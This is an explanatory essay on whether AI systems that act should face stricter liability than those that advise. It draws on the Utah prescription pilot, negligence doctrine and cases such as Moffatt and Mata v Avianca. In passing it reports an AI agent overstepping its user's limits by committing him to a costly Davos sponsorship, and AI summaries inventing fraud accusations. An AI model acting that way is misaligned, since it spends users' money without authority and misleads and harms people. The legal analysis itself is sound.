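# Whether AI systems that act should be held to a higher standard of care than AI systems that advise

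## What changes when an AI system acts instead of advising

An advising AI system is one whose output has no effect until a person acts on it, such as a program that recommends a share, suggests a drug or proposes a route. An acting system is one whose output takes effect without a further human decision, such as a program that buys the share, prescribes the drug or steers the car. Courts have long treated people who give bad advice differently from people who do damage directly. The question is what duties the firms behind an AI system should have once it moves from advising to acting, and how rarely it must make mistakes before it is allowed to act.

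### One prescription renewal, as advice and as an act

Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to handle repeat prescriptions. A patient with arthritis asks for more naproxen, a common painkiller. Two weeks earlier, a hospital put her on apixaban, which prevents blood clots, and the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. The hospital's letter is in her record, but the system misses it and concludes that she can keep taking naproxen.

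In the advising version, that conclusion appears as a suggestion on a doctor's screen, and nothing has happened to the patient yet. The doctor may open the record, find the letter and refuse. Or the doctor, who has already handled forty renewals that afternoon, may trust the suggestion and sign. Lawyers call this reliance, which means acting or refraining from acting because one trusts what one has heard or read. If the doctor signs, the pharmacist dispenses the tablets, and the patient takes them and bleeds.

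In the acting version, the system sends the renewal to the pharmacy itself, so no doctor reads a suggestion, relies on it or signs the renewal. The pharmacist or the patient might still notice the clash, but nobody whose job is to decide on this renewal has looked at it. If the system regularly misreads hospital letters, doctors who review its suggestions also have a chance of spotting the pattern. Without their review, the same mistake can repeat across hundreds of patients until one of them is hurt.

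Utah is testing a system similar to this example. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask a chatbot from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including naproxen and apixaban. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards, and from then on they check 5 to 10% each month. The same software could therefore advise for patient 250 and act for patient 251, although it must first show consistent safety, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that in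 July 2026 the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill calls for fresh clinical judgement, because someone has to adjust doses, watch for side effects and new interactions, and make sure that the drug still works. According to Doctronic's proposal to the state, however, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient. Both descriptions are probably true of some doctors some of the time. The Utah system must run its own checks for interactions, allergies and side effects, and pass difficult cases to a physician, so removing the doctor from the other renewals removes a second check by someone who may know things that the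 software does not. The value of that check depends on the catch rate, the share of a system's errors that a human reviewer notices and stops. If the doctor would have approved a mistaken renewal anyway, the patient loses little protection against that error. She may still lose a visit, since physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks (Stanford Law School, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026).

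### The designs in between

Few products sit cleanly at either end. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale from full human control to full automation, and the levels of automated driving follow the same pattern. The middle of their scale, which Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reprints in order to criticise, covers most of what a clinic might buy. With a changeable default added, it looks like this:

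| Design | In the clinic | If the doctor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | The screen recommends renewal beside an empty form | No prescription goes out |
| Default the doctor can change | The form arrives filled in, ready to edit or sign | No prescription goes out |
| One-click approval | One button signs the whole afternoon's list | No prescription goes out |
| Time to veto | The system sends the renewal at six o'clock unless the doctor stops it | The prescription goes out |
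| Action reported afterwards | The system sends the renewal, then tells the doctor | The prescription has already gone |

The right-hand column determines the classification. A system acts if the renewal goes through when no one responds, and otherwise it advises. One-click approval therefore counts as advising, while proceeding unless someone vetoes counts as acting. A default can also work as a veto, as when a pre-filled form goes out at the end of the day unless someone edits it.

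The test is clear, but it does not measure how well patients are protected. A doctor who approves forty names with one click may think no harder than one who lets the six o'clock deadline pass. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn an advising system into an acting one in practice. A veto period that a doctor actually uses may stop more errors than an approval button. Even a report sent after the system has acted can help, but only if it comes before the patient takes the tablets.

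Shneiderman objects that the scale, as a single line, makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, when a good design can have plenty of both. Sheridan himself later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels. In 2000, he and two colleagues published a refinement, also described in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, that separates four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The clinic could automate the first two completely and leave the choice to the doctor.

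The stages matter more with an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over several steps using software tools. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) contrasts asking a model to draft an email, which the user then sends or discards, with telling an agent to book the cheapest flight, where the agent may search, compare, enter the card details and pay. An agent's builders can insert an approval step, where it must stop until a person confirms the next action. The agent might then search freely but only advise on the payment, so Yao classifies stages of an interaction instead of whole incidents.

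Someone chooses where to put such stops. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a highly capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a weak one may run alone on a simple task. When the clinic's software switches from suggesting renewals to making them automatically, it may be no better or worse than it was the day before. But somebody decided to remove the doctor's signature, and the law can examine that decision. That person may have been the developer, who builds the system, or the deployer, who puts it to work (here, the clinic). The user, who gives the system its instructions, may also change, from the doctor in the advising version to the patient typing to a chatbot in Utah's.

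### What the injured patient would have to prove

If the patient sues, her most likely claim is negligence, the branch of tort law that compensates people for harm caused by carelessness, whether or not they had a contract with the careless party. She generally has to prove five things.

The defendant must have owed her a duty to take reasonable care. A clinic owes this duty to its patients, while a software firm that never met her could more easily dispute it. The defendant must have breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable clinic or firm would have. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains that courts decide what is reasonable from industry practice, research and official guidance, so the standard changes as people learn more about a risk. The breach must have caused the injury, meaning that she would not have bled with proper care. The injury must also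 fall within the scope of liability, which many American courts call proximate cause. Roughly, it must be the sort of harm that made the conduct careless, and no later event may be so independent that the law no longer holds the defendant liable. Finally, the damage must be of a kind that the law compensates, which includes a stomach bleed.

When a system acts instead of advising, causation becomes easier to trace but breach becomes harder to show. In the advising version, the developer can point to the doctor, who had the record and signed anyway. A later decision or event that comes between a defendant's conduct and the harm, called an intervening act, may relieve the defendant of liability. In the acting version nobody signs, so the developer can't make that argument, but the patient no longer has the most obvious person to accuse of carelessness. Negligence law judges the conduct of people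 and firms, so a mistake by software is not in itself a breach. The patient must look further back, to whoever tested the system, whoever chose to let it send renewals and whoever was supposed to be watching it.

Strict liability, which is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless, would spare her much of that search. The patient would still have to connect the renewal to the bleed, but she would not have to show what a better test would have found. Interface notes that strict liability usually applies to abnormally dangerous activities, and describes it as useful where it is clear who should answer for a harm and unreasonably hard for the victim to prove fault. The drawback is that even a clinic that had taken care would have to pay damages.

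The kind of loss matters as much as the kind of fault. The general duty of care covers injury to people and damage to their property. Courts are far more reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, meaning money lost without either, and they usually look for something more, such as a contract or a special relationship of trust. The patient's hospital bill and lost wages are not purely financial loss, because they result from the bleeding. If the system had instead renewed an expensive brand that her insurer refused to cover, she would have lost only money, and her negligence claim would be much weaker.

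Advice and action can each cause physical injury or financial loss, although in many cases the advice causes financial loss and the action causes physical injury. The naproxen suggestion is advice, and it injures her physically. An agent described by Yao acted and caused a financial loss, but no physical injury. Its user had asked it to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A court that treats an acting system more severely than an advising one should be sure that it does so because the system acted, and not because someone was physically injured.

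### Care, reliability and payment

Asking whether acting systems should meet a higher standard raises at least three questions. The first is what care the developer and the deployer owe. The second is the system's required reliability, meaning the highest error rate at which it is acceptable to deploy it for a given task. The third is who pays, which arises only after someone has suffered a loss.

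If the doctor in the clinic's process was catching errors, removing the doctor lets more of them reach patients, and the software must make fewer errors to keep injuries from rising. That is a reason to require more reliable software, but the legal standard can remain reasonable care in the circumstances. A driver owes reasonable care in any weather, and in fog that means driving slowly. Similarly, reasonable care by the clinic would now include more testing, closer monitoring and a way to recall a bad renewal. Much of the disagreement over a "higher standard" may be about whether this is a new rule or the old rule applied to a riskier situation.

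The operator of a reliable system can also be careless. Suppose a clinic's system makes fewer mistakes than any of its doctors, but the clinic never arranged for anyone to receive pharmacists' warnings. A patient injured because a warning went unread has a good argument that the clinic was careless.

High agreement with doctors doesn't settle how reliable a system is either. In the Utah pilot's first five months, Fierce Healthcare reports, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. After a second physician reviewed the disputed ones, at least one reviewer had found renewal appropriate in 97%. But the physicians were relying on information the system had gathered. If it fails to ask about a new blood thinner, a physician who reads its summary may well agree with the mistake. The American College of Physicians raised a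 related objection with the licensing board, that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. The state's agreement with Doctronic lists rates the company must measure, but it sets no threshold they must reach before the pilot can enter its next phase.

Who pays for an injury can change while everything else stays the same. A strict liability rule would make the clinic pay the patient's bill without making the clinic any more careless or the software any less accurate. Insurance can change who pays again. Under the British scheme for automated vehicles, according to Interface, the insurer compensates the victim promptly and then seeks the money from whoever was responsible. Liability does affect incentives, because a firm that pays for every injury has a reason to prevent the ones that are cheap to prevent. But it has no such reason to lower its error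 rate when doing so costs more than the claims it would avoid, so a regulator might still want to set the rate directly.

The Utah agreement separates the question of whether the software may act from the question of who pays for harm, more carefully than most of the argument about it does. The state's licensing division promises not to take action over renewals that the software authorises within the terms, but anyone the software harms keeps every legal remedy. Doctronic's terms of service try to settle the second question by contract; Stanford Law School notes that they disclaim liability for the system. Any such attempt is easier to defend against someone who chose the machine. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know that an AI system is involved in her care. Utah's patients must be notified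 and give consent before the chatbot handles a renewal, whereas the arthritis patient did not consent if her clinic made the switch without telling her.

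## When the giver of bad advice is liable

Before 1963, a person in England who lost money by following careless advice could rarely recover it from the adviser. The main exceptions were advisers who had lied, who had a contract with the person, or who owed special loyalty, as a solicitor does to a client. By contrast, someone injured by a carelessly made product had been able to sue the manufacturer without a contract since *Donoghue v Stevenson* in 1932.

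Judges had several reasons for treating words more leniently than acts. Words can spread to many people. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to make auditors liable in negligence to every lender who might read a careless audit, because they would face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". People also give opinions less carefully in social settings than at work, and listeners know it. A listener can check or ignore advice, while a pedestrian can't do the same with a car. Finally, bad advice usually causes financial loss rather than physical injury, and the courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial loss explains much of the leniency by itself.

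### Assumption of responsibility

*Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) changed the English rule. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, was placing a large order for a customer, Easipower, and had its bank ask Easipower's bank, Heller & Partners, whether Easipower could pay. Heller replied, free of charge, that Easipower was good for its ordinary business. Easipower soon went into liquidation, and Hedley Byrne lost £17,000.

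The agency had no contract with Heller, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that an adviser can owe a duty of care without one. The duty arises when someone with special skill or knowledge gives information or advice, knows or should know that a particular person will trust it, and by doing so takes responsibility for being careful. Lawyers call this an assumption of responsibility. Hedley Byrne still lost, because Heller had headed the letter "without responsibility", and the judges thought a bank could not accept responsibility while disclaiming it.

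Courts look at a firm's outward conduct to decide whether it has assumed responsibility for advice, so a firm should not escape liability merely because none of its staff saw what its chatbot wrote. A firm that sells a tax assistant to small businesses looks much like an adviser. The developer of a general chatbot, which people use for purposes as different as tax and poetry, can more plausibly deny that it took responsibility for any particular answer.

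### Who must have relied on the advice

American law reaches a similar position through the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the common law that many US courts follow. It has separate rules for financial loss and physical harm:

| | Section 552: financial loss | Section 311: physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the false information | Someone acting in the course of business or employment, or with a financial interest in the transaction | Anyone, but especially people whose work is to give information on which safety depends |
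| What they did wrong | Took too little care in obtaining or communicating it | Took too little care in checking or communicating it |
| Who must have relied on it | The claimant, justifiably | The person who received it, reasonably |
| Who can claim | The people whom the giver meant to guide, or knew the recipient would guide, in that transaction or a similar one | The recipient, and anyone else whom the giver should have expected the recipient's action to endanger |

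Under section 311, an injured person may have a claim even if they never heard the advice. In *Randi W. v Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), several school districts had written glowing references for an administrator and left out complaints of sexual misconduct. Another district hired him, and a pupil there alleged that he had molested her. She had never seen the references, but the California Supreme Court allowed her claim to proceed against the districts that wrote them because the people who hired him had allegedly relied on them.

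The patient with arthritis is in the same position when the clinic's software only advises her doctor. She never sees the suggestion that she can keep taking naproxen, but the software's developer should expect a patient to be harmed if the doctor believes a false suggestion. She would still have to show that the developer was careless and that the suggestion influenced the doctor. If he signs every renewal without reading the screen, the suggestion may have made no difference.

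English courts have occasionally gone as far for purely financial loss. In *Ministry of Housing and Local Government v Sharp* (1970), a landowner owed the Ministry £1,828 11s 5d if anyone developed his land, and the local register of land charges recorded the debt. A clerk searched the register for a buyer, missed the entry and issued a clear certificate. By statute the certificate was conclusive in the buyer's favour, so the Ministry lost its claim on the land. The Court of Appeal held the council liable for its clerk's carelessness, even though the Ministry, unlike the buyer, had not relied on the certificate. Lord Denning, one of the judges, said the duty arose because the clerk knew or should have known that others would act on the certificate.

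*Sharp* does not create liability to Cardozo's indeterminate class. The register identified the one party that a missed entry would harm, and the exact sum involved. The certificate was also partly an act, because it had a legal effect that ordinary advice lacks. Nobody had a chance to weigh it against the Ministry's interests before the sale went through.

### Disclaimers and the purpose of the advice

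Heller's disclaimer worked in 1963, and a much less prominent one worked in Ireland in 2017. David Walsh bought business premises after the estate agents Jones Lang LaSalle gave him a brochure with the wrong floor area. The firm had stated in very small print at the foot of a page that buyers should satisfy themselves that the details were correct. Walsh did not measure the building, and he based his bid on the rent per square foot. The High Court initially awarded him €350,000, reasoning that a firm that prints precise measurements must properly warn readers if they are unreliable.

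The Irish Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two. The majority held that the High Court was wrong to find a duty of care first and then ask whether the disclaimer was strong enough to remove it. In a claim over careless words, the disclaimer is part of the evidence on whether any duty arose. The dissenting judges thought the agents knew exactly what Walsh would use the figure for, and that the same disclaimer assured him they had taken every care.

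Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Under the majority's reasoning in *Walsh*, such a notice could prevent a duty from arising, at least for financial loss. But in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house, because such buyers commonly depend on the lender's survey and the disclaimer failed a statutory test of reasonableness. British legislation is stricter about physical harm, and bars a business from using a notice to exclude liability for negligently causing death or personal injury. A warning under the naproxen suggestion would therefore not protect a British clinic the way the small print protected the estate agents.

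Even an adviser who clearly owed a duty is not liable for every loss that follows from bad advice. The standard example is a mountaineer whose doctor carelessly declares his knee fit. He goes on a climb he would have skipped had he known the knee was unfit, and an avalanche injures him. The doctor is not liable for that injury, because the examination did not concern the risk of avalanches.

The UK Supreme Court restated this principle in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021). Grant Thornton, the society's auditor, had told it that it could use hedge accounting, a method that would keep swings in the value of its interest-rate swaps from reducing its reported capital. The advice was wrong. When the error came to light, the society no longer had the capital its regulator required, and it paid more than £32 million to close the swaps early. The lower courts refused to make the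 auditor pay for this, partly because the society had chosen to buy the swaps. The Supreme Court asked what risk the advice was supposed to guard against. The society had wanted to know whether it could hold the swaps without running short of regulatory capital, and its loss came from that shortage. The auditor was liable for only half of the loss, because the society's managers had been imprudent in matching long swaps to its mortgages.

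On the same day, in *Khan v Meadows*, the court applied this test to medical advice. A woman had asked her doctor whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and the doctor wrongly reassured her. She later had a son with both haemophilia and autism. She would not have continued the pregnancy if she had been given correct advice, but she recovered only the costs connected with haemophilia because that was the risk she had asked about.

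This makes the scope of an AI system's task important. If a clinic buys software to check for drug interactions and it wrongly clears naproxen, a bleed caused by the interaction falls within the purpose of the check. A rash caused by the colouring in the tablet probably does not, even though a correct warning would have kept the patient from taking the tablet. General-purpose chatbots are harder to fit into this scheme because the user, rather than the developer, sets the purpose of each conversation, often in a single sentence.

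### A mushroom guide or an aeronautical chart

Courts have been less willing to hold publishers of general information liable than advisers. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms and ate them. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found that the publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book, was not liable. The judges held that product liability covers physical things, not the ideas in a book, and that publishers have no duty to investigate whether the books they sell are accurate.

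The same court had treated aeronautical charts differently. *Aetna v Jeppesen* (1981) followed an airliner's crash near Las Vegas. All the data on the landing chart were correct, but the court held that the chart was a defective product because Jeppesen had drawn two views of the approach as if they shared a scale, when one covered three miles and the other fifteen. In *Brocklesby v United States* (1985), the court held Jeppesen liable for a chart that accurately reproduced a faulty government procedure. The judges in *Winter* explained the difference by comparing a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use directly, and the mushroom book to a book on how to use a compass. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be treated like charts.

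AI output can resemble either the encyclopedia or the chart. A chatbot's general essay on telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones is close to the encyclopedia. A phone app that labels a photographed mushroom "edible" is close to the chart, because its user wants a reading and has little reason to study the theory behind it. The naproxen suggestion is also close to the chart.

Putnam's other defence was that it was selling somebody else's text, and that checking the facts in every title would have been a heavy burden. This defence is harder for a developer to use, even where the output reads like a book, because the developer's own system composes the answer. The developer can reply that nobody could check every answer in advance either, and that liability for each of them would discourage useful general information, a worry the *Winter* judges shared. That is a reason not to demand perfection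 from a general chatbot, but it is weaker for a product that does one dangerous job, which the developer can test thoroughly.

### A refund and a false accusation

Courts have begun to decide such questions for AI answers. *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) is the simplest case. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares, and it replied that he could book first and claim the reduction within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused him the reduction.

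British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, applied the ordinary rules on negligent misstatement. It found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and had caused him a loss because he reasonably relied on what the chatbot said. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was, in effect, a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline also pointed to the correct page on its website, but it could not explain why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another, or check one against the other. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind any other court, and the facts favoured Moffatt because the company was describing its own policy to its own customer.

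On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements in AI-written summaries about a publisher, even though the claimants had not relied on them. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000. In January 2026, searches on Google for the publisher's online shop together with the word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested, had produced summaries that began with "Yes". They linked the publisher to subscription traps and to companies with which it had no connection. None of the cited pages made that link, and the first was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

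Google argued that sensible users can follow the links and know not to trust AI answers blindly. The judges replied that this might be true, but that being able to disprove a statement through further research does not normally free whoever made it from liability. German press law already takes this view of front-page headlines, because many people read no further. The summary was complete and gave readers no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if readers had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

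The court also refused to treat the summary like a list of search results, for which Google is normally liable only after someone reports an obvious violation. Google's system had generated new wording and added accusations that were not on any of the pages. If the court had treated those accusations as other people's statements, the publisher might have had nobody to sue, because no website had published them.

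The ruling is only an interim injunction, for which German law requires no proof of fault, and it awards no damages. It protects the company the summary described and does not decide whether a user who lost money by believing the summary could claim the money back. The court also left open whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains, since the publisher had complained twice. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that the duty to check a summary after a complaint may matter more to search companies than whose statement the summary was.

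Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The Decoder, in *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, expects Google to cite a Berlin decision of 1 June, LG Berlin II (2026), which rejected a perfume company's complaint that Google's AI answers named its brands alongside cheap imitations. The Berlin judges held that Google merely provided the technical means for presenting other people's content. Both rulings could stand, because the Berlin judges were applying a specific test in EU law, whether Google had used a trade mark in its own commercial communication, and nobody claimed that the AI had invented the comparison.

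Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on liability, with decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm pointing the same way as Munich's. The Frankfurt claimant lost, however, because the summary was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The Hamm decision can be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may settle more of the question. The Munich injunction cannot, because German procedure ends appeals over interim injunctions one level below that court.

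### Injured without relying on anything

The argument that people can check advice before relying on it is reasonable to some extent when the victim is the user. Moffatt could have opened the link, and he might have lost his case if the warning had been clearer. The argument is much weaker when applied to the publisher, which could not stop strangers from believing what they read. Like the publisher, the victim of a system that acts usually can't prevent the harm by checking.

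Reliance gives a person like Moffatt or Walsh a claim because it connects the adviser's words to the loss. It also gives the adviser most of its defences. The claimant may not have read the advice, may have ignored a disclaimer, may have been unreasonable to trust it, or may have used it for a purpose the adviser never had in mind. Section 311 relaxes the reliance requirement for physical injury, but someone must still have relied on the information, even if it was not the injured person.

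If the clinic's software sends the naproxen renewal itself, the patient does not have to prove that a doctor relied on its advice. A pedestrian hit by an automated car does not need to have known that the car was automated. Both can bring an ordinary claim for physical injury, though they must still prove that someone was careless. A disclaimer that the clinic or the car's owner accepted will not normally bind the patient or the pedestrian. A system that acts can therefore expose its developer and deployer to more claims, with fewer defences, even if the standard of care stays the same.

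When the loss is purely financial, however, a negligence claim still requires a contract or an assumption of responsibility, so the man whose agent agreed to a sponsorship in Davos would need one or the other to recover his money. He could point to *Henderson v Merrett* (1995), in which the House of Lords extended *Hedley Byrne* from advice to services, in that case managing investors' insurance business at Lloyd's of London. He trusted the agent with a task, and a firm that offers to carry out tasks may have taken responsibility for doing them carefully. A stranger who lost money because of the agent, such as a rival sponsor who missed out on the slot, would usually have no claim.

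## When a human decision in between relieves the adviser

A later human decision does not automatically relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Courts look at what the later person knew and why the earlier conduct was careless. So if the clinic's software only advises, its developer can blame the doctor who signed the renewal, but the signature alone does not relieve the developer.

### Free, deliberate and informed

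If the doctor would have refused the renewal without the software's suggestion, the software was one of the causes of the patient's bleed. A court must still decide whether the doctor's signature was an intervening act that ends the developer's liability. English judges often settle such questions by appealing to common sense, without explaining what common sense requires.

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré concluded in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that when people look for a cause, they look for something abnormal or for a voluntary human act. Asked what caused a fire, people name the dropped cigarette or the short circuit and leave out the oxygen, although the fire needed that too. According to *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018), Hart and Honoré thought a later act cuts off an earlier cause if the act is free, deliberate and informed, and the person acting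 intends to exploit the situation that the earlier event created.

Suppose a builder carelessly leaves a can of petrol beside a shed. If an arsonist finds the can and uses it to burn down the shed, his act breaks the causal chain between the builder's carelessness and the fire. A passer-by who drops a match near the can does not break that chain, however careless he was, because he neither knew about the petrol nor intended a fire.

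The doctor who signs the renewal is like the passer-by. He signs freely and intentionally, but he doesn't know about the hospital's letter, which the software should have brought to his attention, and he isn't exploiting the software's mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* draws a similar rule from British and American cases. A later actor breaks the chain of causation only if he is seriously culpable, usually because he intended the harm and sometimes because he was reckless about it, and negligence is not enough. He must also have a motive that the defendant did not supply, but this doctor signed because of the software's suggestion.

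However, if a doctor opens the letter, sees the apixaban and prescribes naproxen anyway, perhaps because he thinks the patient's pain justifies the risk, the developer has a good defence against that patient's claim. The doctor doesn't fit Hart and Honoré's wording perfectly, since he isn't exploiting anything, but his choice is informed and the missed letter no longer explains it.

Hart and Honoré's theory has fallen out of favour with legal scholars. Jane Stapleton, one of its main critics, called judicial appeals to common sense "an empty slogan" and objected that Hart and Honoré had relied on their own sense of how people talk. Summers replies that psychologists have since tested how people pick out causes, and that the experiments support both principles, although the principles need refinement.

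The principle about abnormality is awkward for AI advice because a court that followed it strictly would treat each doctor more leniently as the habits of all doctors got worse. Hart and Honoré noted that what counts as normal depends on the setting, so oxygen can be the cause of a fire in a laboratory that normally excludes it. In a clinic where doctors always open the record, a doctor who doesn't will stand out and be blamed. If every doctor clicks through forty renewals without looking, the software's error stands out instead.

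### The risks that made the conduct careless

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the successor to the summary of American law that contains sections 311 and 552, instead limits a careless person's liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless (section 29). In one of its illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child. He would be liable if she shot someone, but not if she dropped the gun on her toe, because the gun's weight is not what made it careless to give it to her. Section 34 applies the same limit when another person's independent act also contributed to the harm.

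To apply this to the clinic, a court has to identify what the developer did wrong. Suppose it never tested whether the software could read scanned hospital letters. That was careless because doctors would receive false reassurance, some would believe it, and patients would bleed. The developer remains liable despite the doctor's signature, because a doctor signing because of false reassurance is part of the accident that testing should have prevented. The doctor's trust is also a weak excuse for a developer that sold the software to doctors as trustworthy.

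Hart and Honoré and the *Restatement* agree about a careless doctor but differ more over deliberate wrongdoing. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The theft was free, deliberate and informed, but the decorator was liable because the risk of thieves was what made it careless to leave the door unlocked. Section 34 of the *Restatement* gives that result directly, while Hart and Honoré had to treat such cases separately, as giving others an opportunity to do harm. If a clinic bought software to catch forged requests for opioids and the software let one through, the forger's dishonesty would be a weak defence for the developer.

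Developers often have a better argument on breach than on causation. A firm that builds a tool for doctors can reasonably design it for people who check their work. If the screen displays the hospital's letter beside the suggestion, and the firm has good evidence that doctors read it, the firm may have taken reasonable care. If so, the patient's claim fails, and the court need not decide whether the doctor's decision was an intervening act. But the firm would need to have measured how often doctors refuse wrong renewals, because their ability to refuse is not evidence of how often they do.

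### What a drug maker must tell the doctor

The maker of a dangerous product must normally warn the people who will use it. But under the learned intermediary doctrine, which American courts have applied for decades, the maker of a prescription drug usually has to warn only the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risks. The warning must cover the dangers that the company knows or should know about and tell the doctor how to reduce them. This meets the company's duty to warn even if the doctor never passes the information on. A patient who was told nothing must then seek compensation from the doctor.

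The doctrine covers only warnings, so it does not excuse a company for a contaminated batch. It also protects a company only if its warning was adequate. In *Wyeth v Levine* (2009), Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician tried to inject an anti-nausea drug, Phenergan, directly into a vein. The clinician exceeded the recommended dose, probably hit an artery, and continued after Levine complained of pain. Wyeth's label mentioned the danger of gangrene but did not instruct clinicians to use an intravenous drip, which is safer than direct injection. A Vermont jury found that the clinician's mistakes had not broken the chain of causation, and awarded $7.4 million before a deduction for Levine's earlier settlement with the clinic. The US Supreme Court upheld the judgment against Wyeth in an appeal mainly about whether federal approval of the label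 protected the company.

The doctrine also does not apply when nobody exercises the judgement that justifies it. In *Davis v Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man contracted polio from a vaccine he took at a mass immunisation clinic, where no doctor weighed his individual risks. The Ninth Circuit held that the manufacturer had to see that warnings reached the people taking the vaccine. The *Restatement*'s volume on product liability generalises this rule, requiring a manufacturer to warn patients directly if it has reason to know that health professionals will not be in a position to reduce the risk.

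A patient who proves that the warning was inadequate must also show that a better one would have made a difference. Courts have usually asked whether the doctor would have prescribed something else. In *Himes v Somatics* (2024), the California Supreme Court held that the patient can instead show that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that a reasonable person in her position would then have refused the treatment.

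Courts have not settled whether advising software gets the benefit of this doctrine. If it does, the developer should have to give doctors a warning they can use. A doctor warned that the system does not read scanned letters knows what to look for. If the warning is only that the system can make mistakes, he has to redo all its work, and a clinic that bought the software to save time is unlikely to let him. Software also differs from a drug, whose label describes a danger that the doctor can compare with the patient's history. A developer can't list in advance the patients about whom its software will be wrong.

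The version of the clinic's system that acts looks like the polio clinic, since there is no doctor to warn. The developer could warn the patient, but the patient is probably worse than the software at identifying drug interactions, so making the software safer would do more good.

### The professional's duty to check

A warning to a doctor can protect patients only if the doctor has a duty to act on it. A court considered lawyers' equivalent duty in *Mata v Avianca* (2023). Roberto Mata had sued an airline over an injury on a flight, and his lawyers filed a brief citing judicial decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz had done the research, and Peter LoDuca, who was admitted to practise in that court, signed the brief without checking the cases. When the airline's lawyers reported that they could not find the decisions, Mata's lawyers filed purported texts of them, also from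 ChatGPT.

Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. Yao points out that the two lawyers failed in this duty twice, by submitting the cases and by continuing to defend them after others had questioned whether they existed. The second failure mattered because the judge based the sanctions on bad faith, so a lawyer who made an honest mistake and withdrew the brief at once would have been in a much better position.

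The case shows that a professional who uses an AI system bears some responsibility for its mistakes, though it is sometimes treated as proof that the professional bears all of it. The judge was enforcing the lawyers' duties to the court and had no reason to decide whether OpenAI owed anything to them or to their client.

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in the US Senate. The bill would protect a developer from civil liability for an AI system's errors when a learned professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser, uses the system to serve a client. In exchange, the developer would have to publish documents on how it trained and tested the system and how it intends the system to behave, and explain the system's known limits to the professionals who use it. It would have to update these documents,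 generally within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new kind of failure. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

The argument for the bill is that professionals have training, licences and insurance, and can choose tools sensibly if developers are open about them. Developers might also publish more about their systems' failures if doing so did not help people sue them. The bill resembles the learned intermediary doctrine but protects developers more, since a drug maker that gives an excellent warning can still be liable for making the drug carelessly. Under the bill, a developer could disclose that its software misses one hospital letter in twenty, leave the fault in place, and owe nothing to patients whose doctors failed to catch the error. That would be reasonable if doctors who read the disclosure caught nearly all such errors.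 Otherwise, patients would have to recover everything from their doctors or go without compensation.

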